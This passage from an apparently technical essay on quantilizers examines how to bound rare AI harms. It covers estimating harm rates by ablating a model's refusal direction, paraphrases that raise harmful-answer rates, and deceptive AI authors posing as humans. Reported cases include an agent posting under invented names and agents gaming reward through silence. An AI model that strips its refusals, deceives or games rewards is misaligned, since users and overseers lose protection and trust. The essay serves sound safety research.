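Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of one in a million under the tested model and one half under the unsafe version, and that the ratio p/g is the same for all of them. Each harmful draw from the unsafe version then has a weight of two millionths. About 500 of 1,000 such draws are harmful, and the estimate is within a few per cent of one in a million. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 draws from the tested model would almost certainly include no harmful answers.

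The method depends on being able to compute p(x) and g(x), which is why it works for language models and not for people. It has five steps:

1. Record the network's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. For each of many positions inside the network, the difference between the two averages is a candidate "refusal direction". A further set of prompts serves to choose the best one.
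2. Remove part of that direction from the activations while the model writes. The model then refuses less often.
3. Bring the unsafe version closer to the original, by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token and by handing over to the original after a certain number of tokens.
4. Try many settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that best fits the harmful answers the original would give.
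5. Draw 1,000 answers per request from this version and apply the formula.

Most of the resulting estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. In other tests 500 samples were enough, so the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts when asked harmless but leading questions, and the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling.

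The agreement covers only harms that are not very rare. The comparison excluded every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, which was 73% of requests for Phi-4. Estimates far below one in 10,000 therefore have no independent check. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models such as Mythos 5. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. For an agent or a long conversation, they would also have to simulate how the user responds.

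### An unbiased estimate is not an upper limit

The formula is *unbiased*, meaning its estimates average out to the true harm rate over many repetitions of the experiment. But a designer runs the experiment only once, and most runs can give an estimate far below the true rate.

Suppose the tested model does harm in two ways. It gives an openly harmful answer with probability one in a million, and subtly sabotaged advice with probability one in 10,000. Steering makes the first common but reduces the probability of the second to one in a million, because sabotage has nothing to do with refusing. In 999 experiments out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version contains no sabotage, and the estimate is about one in a million. In the remaining experiment, one sabotaged answer with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1. The estimates are correct on average, but 99.9%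 of them are a hundred times too low. A designer who relied on one of these low estimates and chose q = 0.01 would believe that the quantilizer's harm rate was at most 0.0001, when the true bound was 0.01.

A real upper limit on the tested model's harm rate requires a bound on W, the largest value of p(x)/g(x) for any harmful answer x. The tested model's harm rate is at most W times the unsafe version's, by the same argument that limits a quantilizer's cost. If steering made every harmful answer at least 20 times as likely, W would be at most 1/20, and the tested model's harm rate would be at most 1/20 of the unsafe version's. But the samples show the ratio only for the harmful answers they contain.

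The mixing in step 3 guarantees that p(x)/g(x) can't exceed (1/α)ᵗ if the original model has weight α at each token and takes over after t tokens. For α = 0.5 and t = 20, this bound is about a million. The bound is never less than 1, so the limit on the harm rate that designers can prove this way is never below 3/n, the limit they would get from n ordinary draws with no harm.

Importance sampling is much better at ruling a model out. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased, nonnegative estimate exceeds 20 times the true harm rate in at most 5% of experiments, so dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% *lower* limit on the rate. An estimate of one in 1,000 puts the rate above one in 20,000 with 95% confidence, but an estimate of one in a billion is compatible with almost any rate.

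### The same question in other words

Each of these estimates is for one exact wording of a request. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They did not try to make the paraphrases more effective than the originals.

Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² for a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. It was 300 million times higher, at 1.5 × 10⁻³, for a paraphrase about ways to "belittle" someone.

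With q = 10⁻⁶, the first figure gives a bound of 5 × 10⁻¹²/10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one harmful answer in 200,000. The second gives 1,500, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. If users choose between the two wordings, the base harm rate is the average of the two figures, weighted by how often users choose each wording. Even if only one user in 1,000 chose the second, the average would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound would be 1.5, which is still above 1. The second wording contributes less than the first only if fewer than about one user in 300 million chooses it.

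This paraphrase is the worst of 25, and picking the highest of so many noisy estimates exaggerates the difference. The original figure could also be one of the underestimates described above, and checking it would take hundreds of billions of ordinary samples. But noise doesn't explain the general pattern of higher harm rates under the worst paraphrase. Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests, first in the original wording and then in the worst paraphrase. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

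Operators who always use the same prompt can avoid the problem by testing that prompt. But most prompts include a task description that changes every time, so the bound on the base distribution's harm rate has to hold on average over all the prompts the system will receive.

### Probability over prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the simplest form of this problem, which they call *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a random prompt leads the model to a particular output, when that output is too rare to find by sampling. The model always writes its most probable next token, so only the prompt is random.

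The experiments used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random token strings as prompts. For each kind, running about 4.3 billion prompts gave the true probabilities of the output tokens, and the experiments used 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

One family of methods uses importance sampling again, this time over prompts. The algorithm searches for prompts that trigger the output, samples more of those, and reweights. If it can't find a trigger, its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give an extreme case in which this must fail. Their hypothetical model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. Finding a prompt that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the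 hash as random.

The alternative, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, does not require finding an input that triggers the output. It splits the model's final activations on each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different prompts as if they were independent. The 65,536 prompts yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the output. Both families of methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

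That ranking depends on a correction that nobody could make in practice. Wu and Hilton scored each method with the loss m − 1 − ln m, where m is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the true probabilities are not available in a real deployment.

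The loss suits a quantilizer well. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed proxy utility, the same formula gave the shortfall in the guarantee, and understating k produced a far larger shortfall than overstating it. An estimate of zero would put no lower limit on q.

Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with a family of losses that stay finite when the estimate is zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also added a new method, which breaks one rare event into a sequence of more common ones. It keeps the sets of activations that come closest to producing the output, generates variations on them, and raises the threshold at each step. If a tenth of the sets pass at each of eight steps, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸.

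On the same three models, the new method's estimates were centred closest to the true values. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high, most of all for the rarest outputs. The new method produced some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the distribution they fitted to the activations.

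By that standard, designers who choose q should prefer the method that tends to overestimate. That tendency comes from a false assumption of independence, which could produce underestimates for another model or behaviour. The experiments also provide little evidence about large models, since they concern single tokens after random strings in networks of at most four layers.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

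Jones and colleagues work with full-size models and ask how much worse the most dangerous prompt will be when a system meets many more prompts than its testers tried. They call the probability that a prompt produces a certain behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
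3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample and predicts this shape for many distributions. It implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For example, suppose that the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top prompt in 1,000 has one of one in 10,000. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast continues like this:

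| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the top prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

The choice of q depends on the harm rate averaged over all prompts, which here is about 1.3 per million. Roughly nine-tenths of that average comes from the most dangerous thousandth of prompts, and a test with 1,000 prompts contains about one of them. Such a test would usually greatly underestimate the average harm rate, even if it measured the rate for each prompt perfectly.

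For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

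The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat underestimates as the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. For choosing q, the forecasts are much less reliable than the 95% limits that sampling provides, and multiplying them by ten would not cover the worst underestimates.

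Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer by repeated sampling took too much compute. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates, which need less compute, could replace repeated sampling. In their test, they used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the risk from the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they describe the split as random, and if they split by paraphrase, almost every held-out request was very similar to one they had already measured.

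Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption fails when users adapt to the model's refusals or when operators write a new prompt to improve the model's output.

### Prompting for greater ability

Adam Jermyn's essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that prompts of this kind undermine the whole approach. He writes that the natural way to build a quantilizer from a language model is to ask for the plan of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, draw many plans and return the best. With one draw, the plan is about as safe and useful as a random good person's, although the model might instead write as someone who only thinks he is good.

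The designers can get more out of the model by asking for an extremely capable good person, but this changes which authors the base distribution contains. Jermyn imagines a brilliant biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Drawing more plans and keeping the best shifts the authors further towards people who are unlikely to exist. Eventually the best plan may come from a non-human author, such as a deceptive AI posing as a capable and well-meaning biologist. Jermyn sees no way to prevent this.

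A prompt that narrows the model's authors to a fraction r of those it would otherwise imitate can multiply the probability of any action by up to 1/r, just as a quantilizer can multiply it by up to 1/q. Together, they can multiply it by up to 1/(rq). Suppose one plan in a million from the ordinary prompt comes from a deceptive AI, and a request for extreme ability fits one author in 1,000, including every deceptive AI. With that request added to the prompt, one plan in 1,000 comes from a deceptive AI. If those plans score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses one 10% of the time. A designer who had measured the harm rate under the ordinary prompt would have expected at most 0.01%.

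Remeasuring the harm rate under the new prompt would correct this, as long as the judge recognises a deceptive plan. Such authors are also less hypothetical now, since an agent in AISI's tests argued its case on a public website under invented human names, and such text can end up in training data.

Jermyn also doubts that the gain justifies the extra computation. Best-of-1,000 takes 1,000 times as much computation as a single answer and picks out the top thousandth, which is equivalent to halving the pool of answers about ten times. He suspects that a larger model with more training would be a better use of that computation.

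Commenters on the essay concede some of this. One replies that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than other kinds of optimizer when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection, and were never supposed to make generative models safer. The commenter also sees unsafe training data as a bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and selection, and suggests that training a second model on the selected outputs might avoid the need to draw so many samples. Each answer would then take little compute, but the second model would imitate the quantilizer imperfectly and add errors of its own.

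Another reply says the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn agrees that useful limits are doubtful. The reply overstates what the theorem requires, because the proof needs only a limit on the average harm under the base distribution. The objection still holds in practice, because no number of samples can establish a limit on that average without a cap on severity.

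Another proposal is to raise the model's ability gradually. The designers would keep asking for merely good work, but would train the model on its own outputs so that the work it produced for that request improved over time. Jermyn grants that small steps might avoid a sudden switch from human authors to a deceptive AI, but he is not much reassured, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model. The effect of small steps on the bound also compounds. If each round retrained the model on only the better half of its own output, ten rounds could make an action 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start, so the bound would have to be 1,024 times the harm rate measured before the first round.

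## How do rare, severe or unrecognised harms defeat the bound?

Suppose actions drawn from a base distribution, whether a person's or a language model's, can cause two kinds of harm. A common harm has probability 0.01 and a cost of 10 units, so it adds 0.1 to the base cost. A rare harm has probability 10⁻⁷ and a cost of 10⁹ units, so it adds 100. The rare harm is a *tail harm*, one so rare that ordinary samples miss it and so severe that it can dominate the base cost.

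A million draws miss the tail harm about 90% of the time. When they do, the sample's average cost is about 0.1, while the base distribution's true expected cost is 100.1. The estimate and any quantilizer bound calculated from it are then about a thousand times too low. At q = 0.01, operators who trusted the sample would expect a cost of at most 10, but the theorem guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 10,010.

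The operators would see no sign of this in the sample. It contains about 10,000 common harms, so the average looks precise, and the usual normal-distribution formula gives a 95% upper limit of 0.102. Most of the other samples would give too high an estimate, because a single tail harm among a million draws raises the average to about 1,000. To estimate the base cost to within 20%, the operators would need to see about 100 tail harms, which takes a billion draws.

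The rule of three does better if the operators have a severity cap. With a cap of 10⁹, it limits what unseen harms add to the base cost to 3 × 10⁹/10⁶ = 3,000, well above the true 100. But if the operators took the cap from the worst harm in the sample, which is 10, the limit would be only 0.00003.

### Why a larger sample can't replace the cap

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no cleverer method gets around this. If we know only that a quantity has a finite mean, no sample, however large, gives a useful confidence limit on that mean. Their theorem concerns quantities whose mean could be any real number. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, states the version that matters for hidden cost. If we know only that a quantity is non-negative,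 no sample gives a useful upper confidence limit on its mean.

We can't use a sample to distinguish the true distribution from one with an extra, very rare harm. Suppose someone claims that a method gives a valid 95% upper limit on the base cost for any distribution of costs.

1. Alter the true distribution slightly, so that with probability 10⁻⁹ a draw does an extra harm of cost 10¹⁵. The base cost is now at least a million.
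2. Take 3 million draws from the altered distribution. With probability 99.7%, none of them does the extra harm, and the sample looks exactly like one from the true distribution.
3. To be valid for the altered distribution, the method must give a limit of at least a million in 95% of samples.
4. Since the samples nearly always look the same, it must also give a limit of at least a million in almost 95% of samples from the true distribution, even if the true base cost is tiny.
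5. The figure of a million was arbitrary. With a rarer and costlier extra harm, the same argument works for any figure, so a valid method must answer "infinity" about 95% of the time.

The theorem also covers sampling plans that use the results so far to decide when to stop. It doesn't affect limits on a harm rate, because a probability can't exceed 1. It also allows *lower* limits on the base cost, which follow from Markov's inequality as they did for importance sampling. Sampling alone can therefore show that the base cost is too high, but not that it is low enough.

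The designers have to assume something about the tail to get an upper limit. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), the classical methods require a known range, a known limit on the variance or some other condition on the tail. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) likewise concludes that a mean cannot be estimated without a known limit on some *moment*, the average of a power of the quantity.

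Such a limit can be as hard to justify as a severity cap. In the example, the average squared cost is about 10¹¹. Designers who knew this could use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that unseen harms add at most about 550 to the base cost. But almost all of that average comes from the tail harm, so in a sample that missed it, the average squared cost would be about 1.

### Heavy tails and limits on KL divergence

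The 1/q theorem still limits the quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times the base cost, even if nobody can measure the base cost. But the operators then lose the bound B, which they need to choose q.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't give even this relative guarantee. The table shows the highest probability a new policy can give the example's tail harm under three limits, each based on a factor of ten.

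| Limit on the new policy | Highest probability of the tail harm | Expected cost from it |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (base distribution) | 0.0000001 | 100 |
| Largest density ratio at most 10 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| Average density ratio at most 10 | 0.00095 | 950,000 |
| KL divergence at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 | 0.17 | 170 million |

If the costs have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, a KL limit places no limit at all on expected cost. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite mean. However small the KL limit, some policy within it has a mean as large as we like. The proof has three steps:

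1. Choose a high level t and raise the probability of exceeding it to m/t, for some fixed number m.
2. Every value above t adds at least t times its probability, so together these values contribute at least m to the mean.
3. The KL divergence is roughly m/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

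Suppose the probability of a cost above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, so the base distribution's expected cost is 2. A policy can raise the probability of a cost above one million from 10⁻¹² to 0.00005. Its expected cost is then over 100, although its KL divergence from the base distribution is less than 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 20 here, because that is the average cost of the worst 1% of draws. The general bound guarantees only a limit of 200.

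Kwa and colleagues apply the theorem to errors in a reward model. A policy can get an enormous average reward by exploiting rare errors while doing no better than the base model by the true standard. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are light-tailed, a KL limit does bound the average error.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and found none that would raise a policy's average reward much while keeping the policy close to the chat model. A policy that wrote the best sequence found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is decent evidence that those reward models' scores have light tails,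 though they note that they could not search every sequence. It is not evidence about harm that the scores leave out.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) look for limits that do control heavy tails. They use Rényi divergences, a family of measures indexed by an order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio, and as the order goes to infinity the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For a q-quantilizer this last measure is at most ln(1/q), so a quantilizer satisfies the strictest limit in the family. In the paper's experiments, higher orders controlled extreme rewards better than KL divergence did.

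Their guarantees for orders above 1 assume that the probability of harm exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The expected maximum of n draws then grows no faster than in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). Best-of-n can't return anything more harmful than the worst of its n draws, so the same growth limits its unrecognised harm. With θ = 0.5, going from 10 samples to 1,000 multiplies this limit by about 9, while the general guarantee becomes 100 times weaker. But a sample can't establish K and θ for the part of the tail it has missed, and the assumption excludes tails that fall as a power of t.

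The problem remains open for KL limits. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves its guarantees only for light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Do the worst harms rank highest?

Like any other harm, a tail harm is amplified by the full factor of 1/q only if the actions that cause it rank above the cutoff. If they do, and q = 0.01, the expected harm rises from 100 to 10,000.

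Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has drawn diagrams that plot each action by its proxy utility and its hidden cost. In the hopeful case, many actions that score well on the proxy have little hidden cost, and costly actions form only a thin tail at the very top. A quantilizer then selects mostly mediocre actions if q is too large, and only actions from the costly tail if q is too small. In another diagram, every high-scoring action is costly, so no choice of q helps and the designers need a better proxy.

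A rare harm can account for most of the expected harm if it is severe enough. At q = 0.01, the tail harm occurs in one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's choices but may account for nearly all of its expected harm. Testing the finished system on 30,000 outputs would miss it 74% of the time.

Armstrong also suggests a variant that selects from all actions scoring within a certain percentage of the best score. It is less likely to select mediocre actions but more likely to select only from the harmful tail. It also loses the 1/q guarantee, because the total base probability of those actions may be close to zero.

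Too small a q can also remove the benefit of selecting by proxy utility. Suppose actions' true quality is normally distributed, and proxy utility equals quality except for one action in 1,000, which scores 100 points too high regardless of its quality. With q = 0.01, a tenth of the selected actions are these mis-scored ones, and average quality is still about 2.4 standard deviations above the base average. With q = 0.001, every selected action is mis-scored, and average quality is the same as with imitation.

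Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for a system that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the scoring error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the base level. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average quality keeps rising.

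Independence matters a great deal here. Kwa and colleagues also describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for middling actions, those within one standard deviation of the mean. With a high enough threshold, nearly all the selected actions are middling ones with lucky errors. (They give the limiting average quality as zero. It should be one standard deviation above the mean, because the better middling actions need less luck to pass.)

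*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) collects several theoretical results that give reason to expect the worst harms to rank high. In one, pursuing a goal that omits some of what people care about can make the omitted things arbitrarily bad when resources are limited. In another, policies that maximize reward tend to seek power. According to a third, an agent that seeks near-certain reward over a long period must gain extensive control over anything that threatens it, including people.

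These results are about optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, and many severe harms are unrelated to such behaviour. For example, a fatal crash ends the trip, so it scores badly if the proxy rewards arriving. The danger is greatest when causing harm is a way to get a high score, as with the accounting fraud or taking control of the score itself. Designers can't plot the hidden cost, so they can't tell from a sample which of Armstrong's diagrams describes their situation.

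### Harms that nobody recognises

Even a harm that isn't rare can go unmeasured if nobody recognises it. Suppose one building project in 1,000 uses a cheap insulating material that everyone believes is safe, and each use causes illness decades later, amounting to 10,000 units of harm. The base distribution's expected harm is then 10 units per project, but no harm from the material would appear in a log of 3 million projects, or even 3 billion.

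If the proxy utility rewards low cost, a quantilizer could amplify this harm by the same factor as the accountants' fraud, raising the expected hidden harm to 1,000 at q = 0.01. A severity cap wouldn't help operators who apply the rule of three to such a log, because zero recorded harms doesn't mean that every use was harmless.

Planting known harms to test the log doesn't help either, since nobody can plant a kind of harm they don't know about. The count of harms also comes out too low when the judge mistakes a language model's deceptive plan for an honest one.

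### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

Imitators can create tail harms that are missing from the human record because no human would ever cause them. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take any model that has predicted the demonstrator well so far. Build a second model that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximizing the agent's score.
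2. Both models have made the same predictions, so no past observation favours one over the other.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, because it must describe the event, the score and a search for a high-scoring policy. Its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
4. When the event finally happens, the imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), even if the demonstrator would never behave that way.

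An optimizer can exploit this probability. If the event and the score are simple, Δ can be fairly small. Suppose Δ is 20 bits, so the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million. An agent with a KL limit of ln 100 could then make the switch 38% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same KL limit, but it also limits the density ratio, so the probability of the switch is at most about one in 10,000.

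The quantilizer is much safer, but its guarantee is relative to the imitator, not the demonstrator, who never behaves this way. An agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the demonstrator. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the demonstrator and the agent are both within any chosen KL divergence of the imitator, yet the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the demonstrator never does.

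More demonstrations don't solve the problem, since Δ depends on the new event and not directly on the amount of data. As data accumulates, only the simplest events stop being new, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

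If operators choose q using a harm rate measured in familiar situations, that rate may therefore not apply after the first unfamiliar one. A long deployment is likely to contain many unfamiliar situations, and each gives the quantilizer another chance to make the switch.

To see whether real imitators have a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained agents from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher, and the original model played a student. The reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent's total KL divergence from the original model was capped at 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

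The agents learned to stay silent. When the teacher was silent, the student often gave an empty reply, which the scorer rated as neutral and rewarded with 0.5 out of 1. Switching to silence used much of the KL allowance in the first few replies, but staying silent afterwards used very little of it. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the agents were silent about as often or more often, so a small average divergence per token did not prevent this behaviour.

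GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time over those of the agents with a limit of 10, and 89% of the time over those of the agents with a limit of 20. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The model had probably treated such behaviour as more likely than its training data justified.

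The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, and the result was rude rather than catastrophic. The proof also relies on a form of Bayesian reasoning that no computer can carry out. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, like the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

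### Hidden effects with no limit in either direction

None of these problems disproves the 1/q theorem. But the theorem doesn't apply if hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be unlimited. Carey proves that in that case every policy except exact imitation loses its guarantee.

Any policy that differs from the base distribution must take some action *a* more often than the base distribution does and some action *b* less often. The designers can't rule out that *a* does great hidden harm and *b* does great hidden good, in amounts that cancel out exactly under the base distribution. The demonstrations then have an average hidden cost of zero, which satisfies any base-cost bound. But the new policy's net hidden cost is positive, because it takes *a* more often and *b* less often. Scaling up both effects by the same factor makes that cost arbitrarily large while the base distribution's average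 stays at zero.

Even with q = 0.99, a quantilizer can do far more net harm than the base distribution. Suppose action *a* contributes a million units of expected harm under the base distribution and action *b* contributes a million units of expected good. If *b* is in the bottom 1% of the ranking and *a* is above the cut, the quantilizer never takes *b* and takes *a* about 1% more often. The expected net harm from the two actions is then about 1.01 million units, compared with zero under the base distribution.

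Imitation keeps its guarantee only if someone can justify the bound on the average hidden effect, and sampling can't justify it either. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses Bahadur and Savage's theorem to show that, without further assumptions, no method can give a finite confidence interval even for the average of outcomes that have no limit in either direction.

How much this matters depends on the task. A system that fills in forms may have few large hidden benefits to lose, but an autonomous system with a broad task could affect distant events, for better or worse, in ways nobody can trace.

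### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful case for a very low base cost may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, this is the risk *if the argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

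Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The probability that both occur is then one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate.

The chance that the argument for a low base rate is flawed limits how small q can be. With a budget of one catastrophe per 10,000 tasks, a base rate of one in a billion would allow q = 0.00001. If the argument is flawed and the true rate is one in 1,000, dividing that rate by q gives a bound of 100, which guarantees nothing because probabilities can't exceed 1. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, the best overall guarantee for this quantilizer is a catastrophe probability of about 0.0011, eleven times the budget. To stay within budget, the operators need q ≥ 0.01. If both the chance of a flaw and the harm rate given a flaw were 1%, they would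 need q = 1.

A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions also miss many mistakes. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures include many errors that would not change a paper's conclusion, so they are only a rough guide to how often a safety argument fails.

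The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, shows how possible errors in a long argument can undermine a tiny risk estimate. One analysis estimated the risk of the collider creating a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

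Two researchers found a gap in the safety analysis five years after the accelerator started running. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived. The corrected risk estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it depended on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. For a quantilizer, the theory includes the 1/q theorem, whose proof is short and easy to check. The model includes the severity cap, the choice of unit and the claim that the test resembles actual use, all of which are much easier to get wrong. A bug that makes the system rank the wrong list would be a calculation error. Research on quantilizers and best-of-n has also contained errors. Carey's theorem on limited losses and Khalaf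 and colleagues' theorem on turning points are both overstated.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that for an estimate as low as one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher. They add that someone who gives their argument only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million. With the same budget of one in 10,000, that raises the smallest permissible q from 0.00001 to 0.001.

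## What can justify a quantile size when the worst harms cannot be measured?

Operators who can't measure the worst harms still have to choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. It also warns that operators may be tempted to accept more risk, because doing so seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Every available answer replaces the missing measurement with an assumption that the operators have to defend in some other way.

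### Limiting what an action can do

The most direct approach is to enforce a severity cap instead of estimating one. Operators can limit payments, cut the system off from the internet, allow only reversible actions or require a person's signature before anything is released. If no action can cost more than S, a harm rate is enough to bound the base cost. In the earlier example with a $100 budget, q = 0.01 and a $1 million cap, the operators needed 3 million harm-free draws. With a $10,000 cap, they need only 30,000. If the cap is no higher than the budget, they don't need a quantilizer, because even the highest-scoring action can't exceed the budget.

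The assumption is that the cap holds for every action the base distribution might produce. If a fraction f of draws gets around it and can then cost up to L, the base-cost bound becomes

hS + fL,

where h is the rate of harms that stay under the cap. Suppose h is one in 1,000, S is $10,000 and the budget is $1,000 per task. The capped harms contribute $10, which allows q = 0.01. If one draw in 100 million escapes the cap and can do $10 billion of damage, the escapes contribute another $100, and the smallest permissible q is 0.11. It would take 300 million draws without an escape to support that value of f by sampling, so in practice the evidence has to come from the engineering of the barrier.

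Selection can also favour escapes when getting around a limit helps with the task, as it could with AISI's hacking agents. Many small payments can add up to a large loss, so the operators need a cap on the total as well as on each action. They also need to restrict the system's power to build other agents. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents, so a single permitted action could release an optimizer with no limit on q.

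Severity caps are hardest to set for a system whose only output is advice. Operators can stop it from sending money or running code, but the harm depends on what readers do with the advice, which no payment limit covers. A cap strict enough to prevent that harm would also prevent most of the good the advice could do. Severity caps therefore suit narrow jobs such as paying invoices much better than open-ended ones such as research.

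### Filtering the base distribution

Operators can also lower the harm rate by removing harmful actions before the quantilizer ranks what is left. Suppose a filter removes 99% of harms and 5% of all outputs. For a harm rate h, the harms that remain have probability 0.01h, and the outputs that remain have probability 0.95. The new harm rate is

0.01h/0.95 ≈ h/95,

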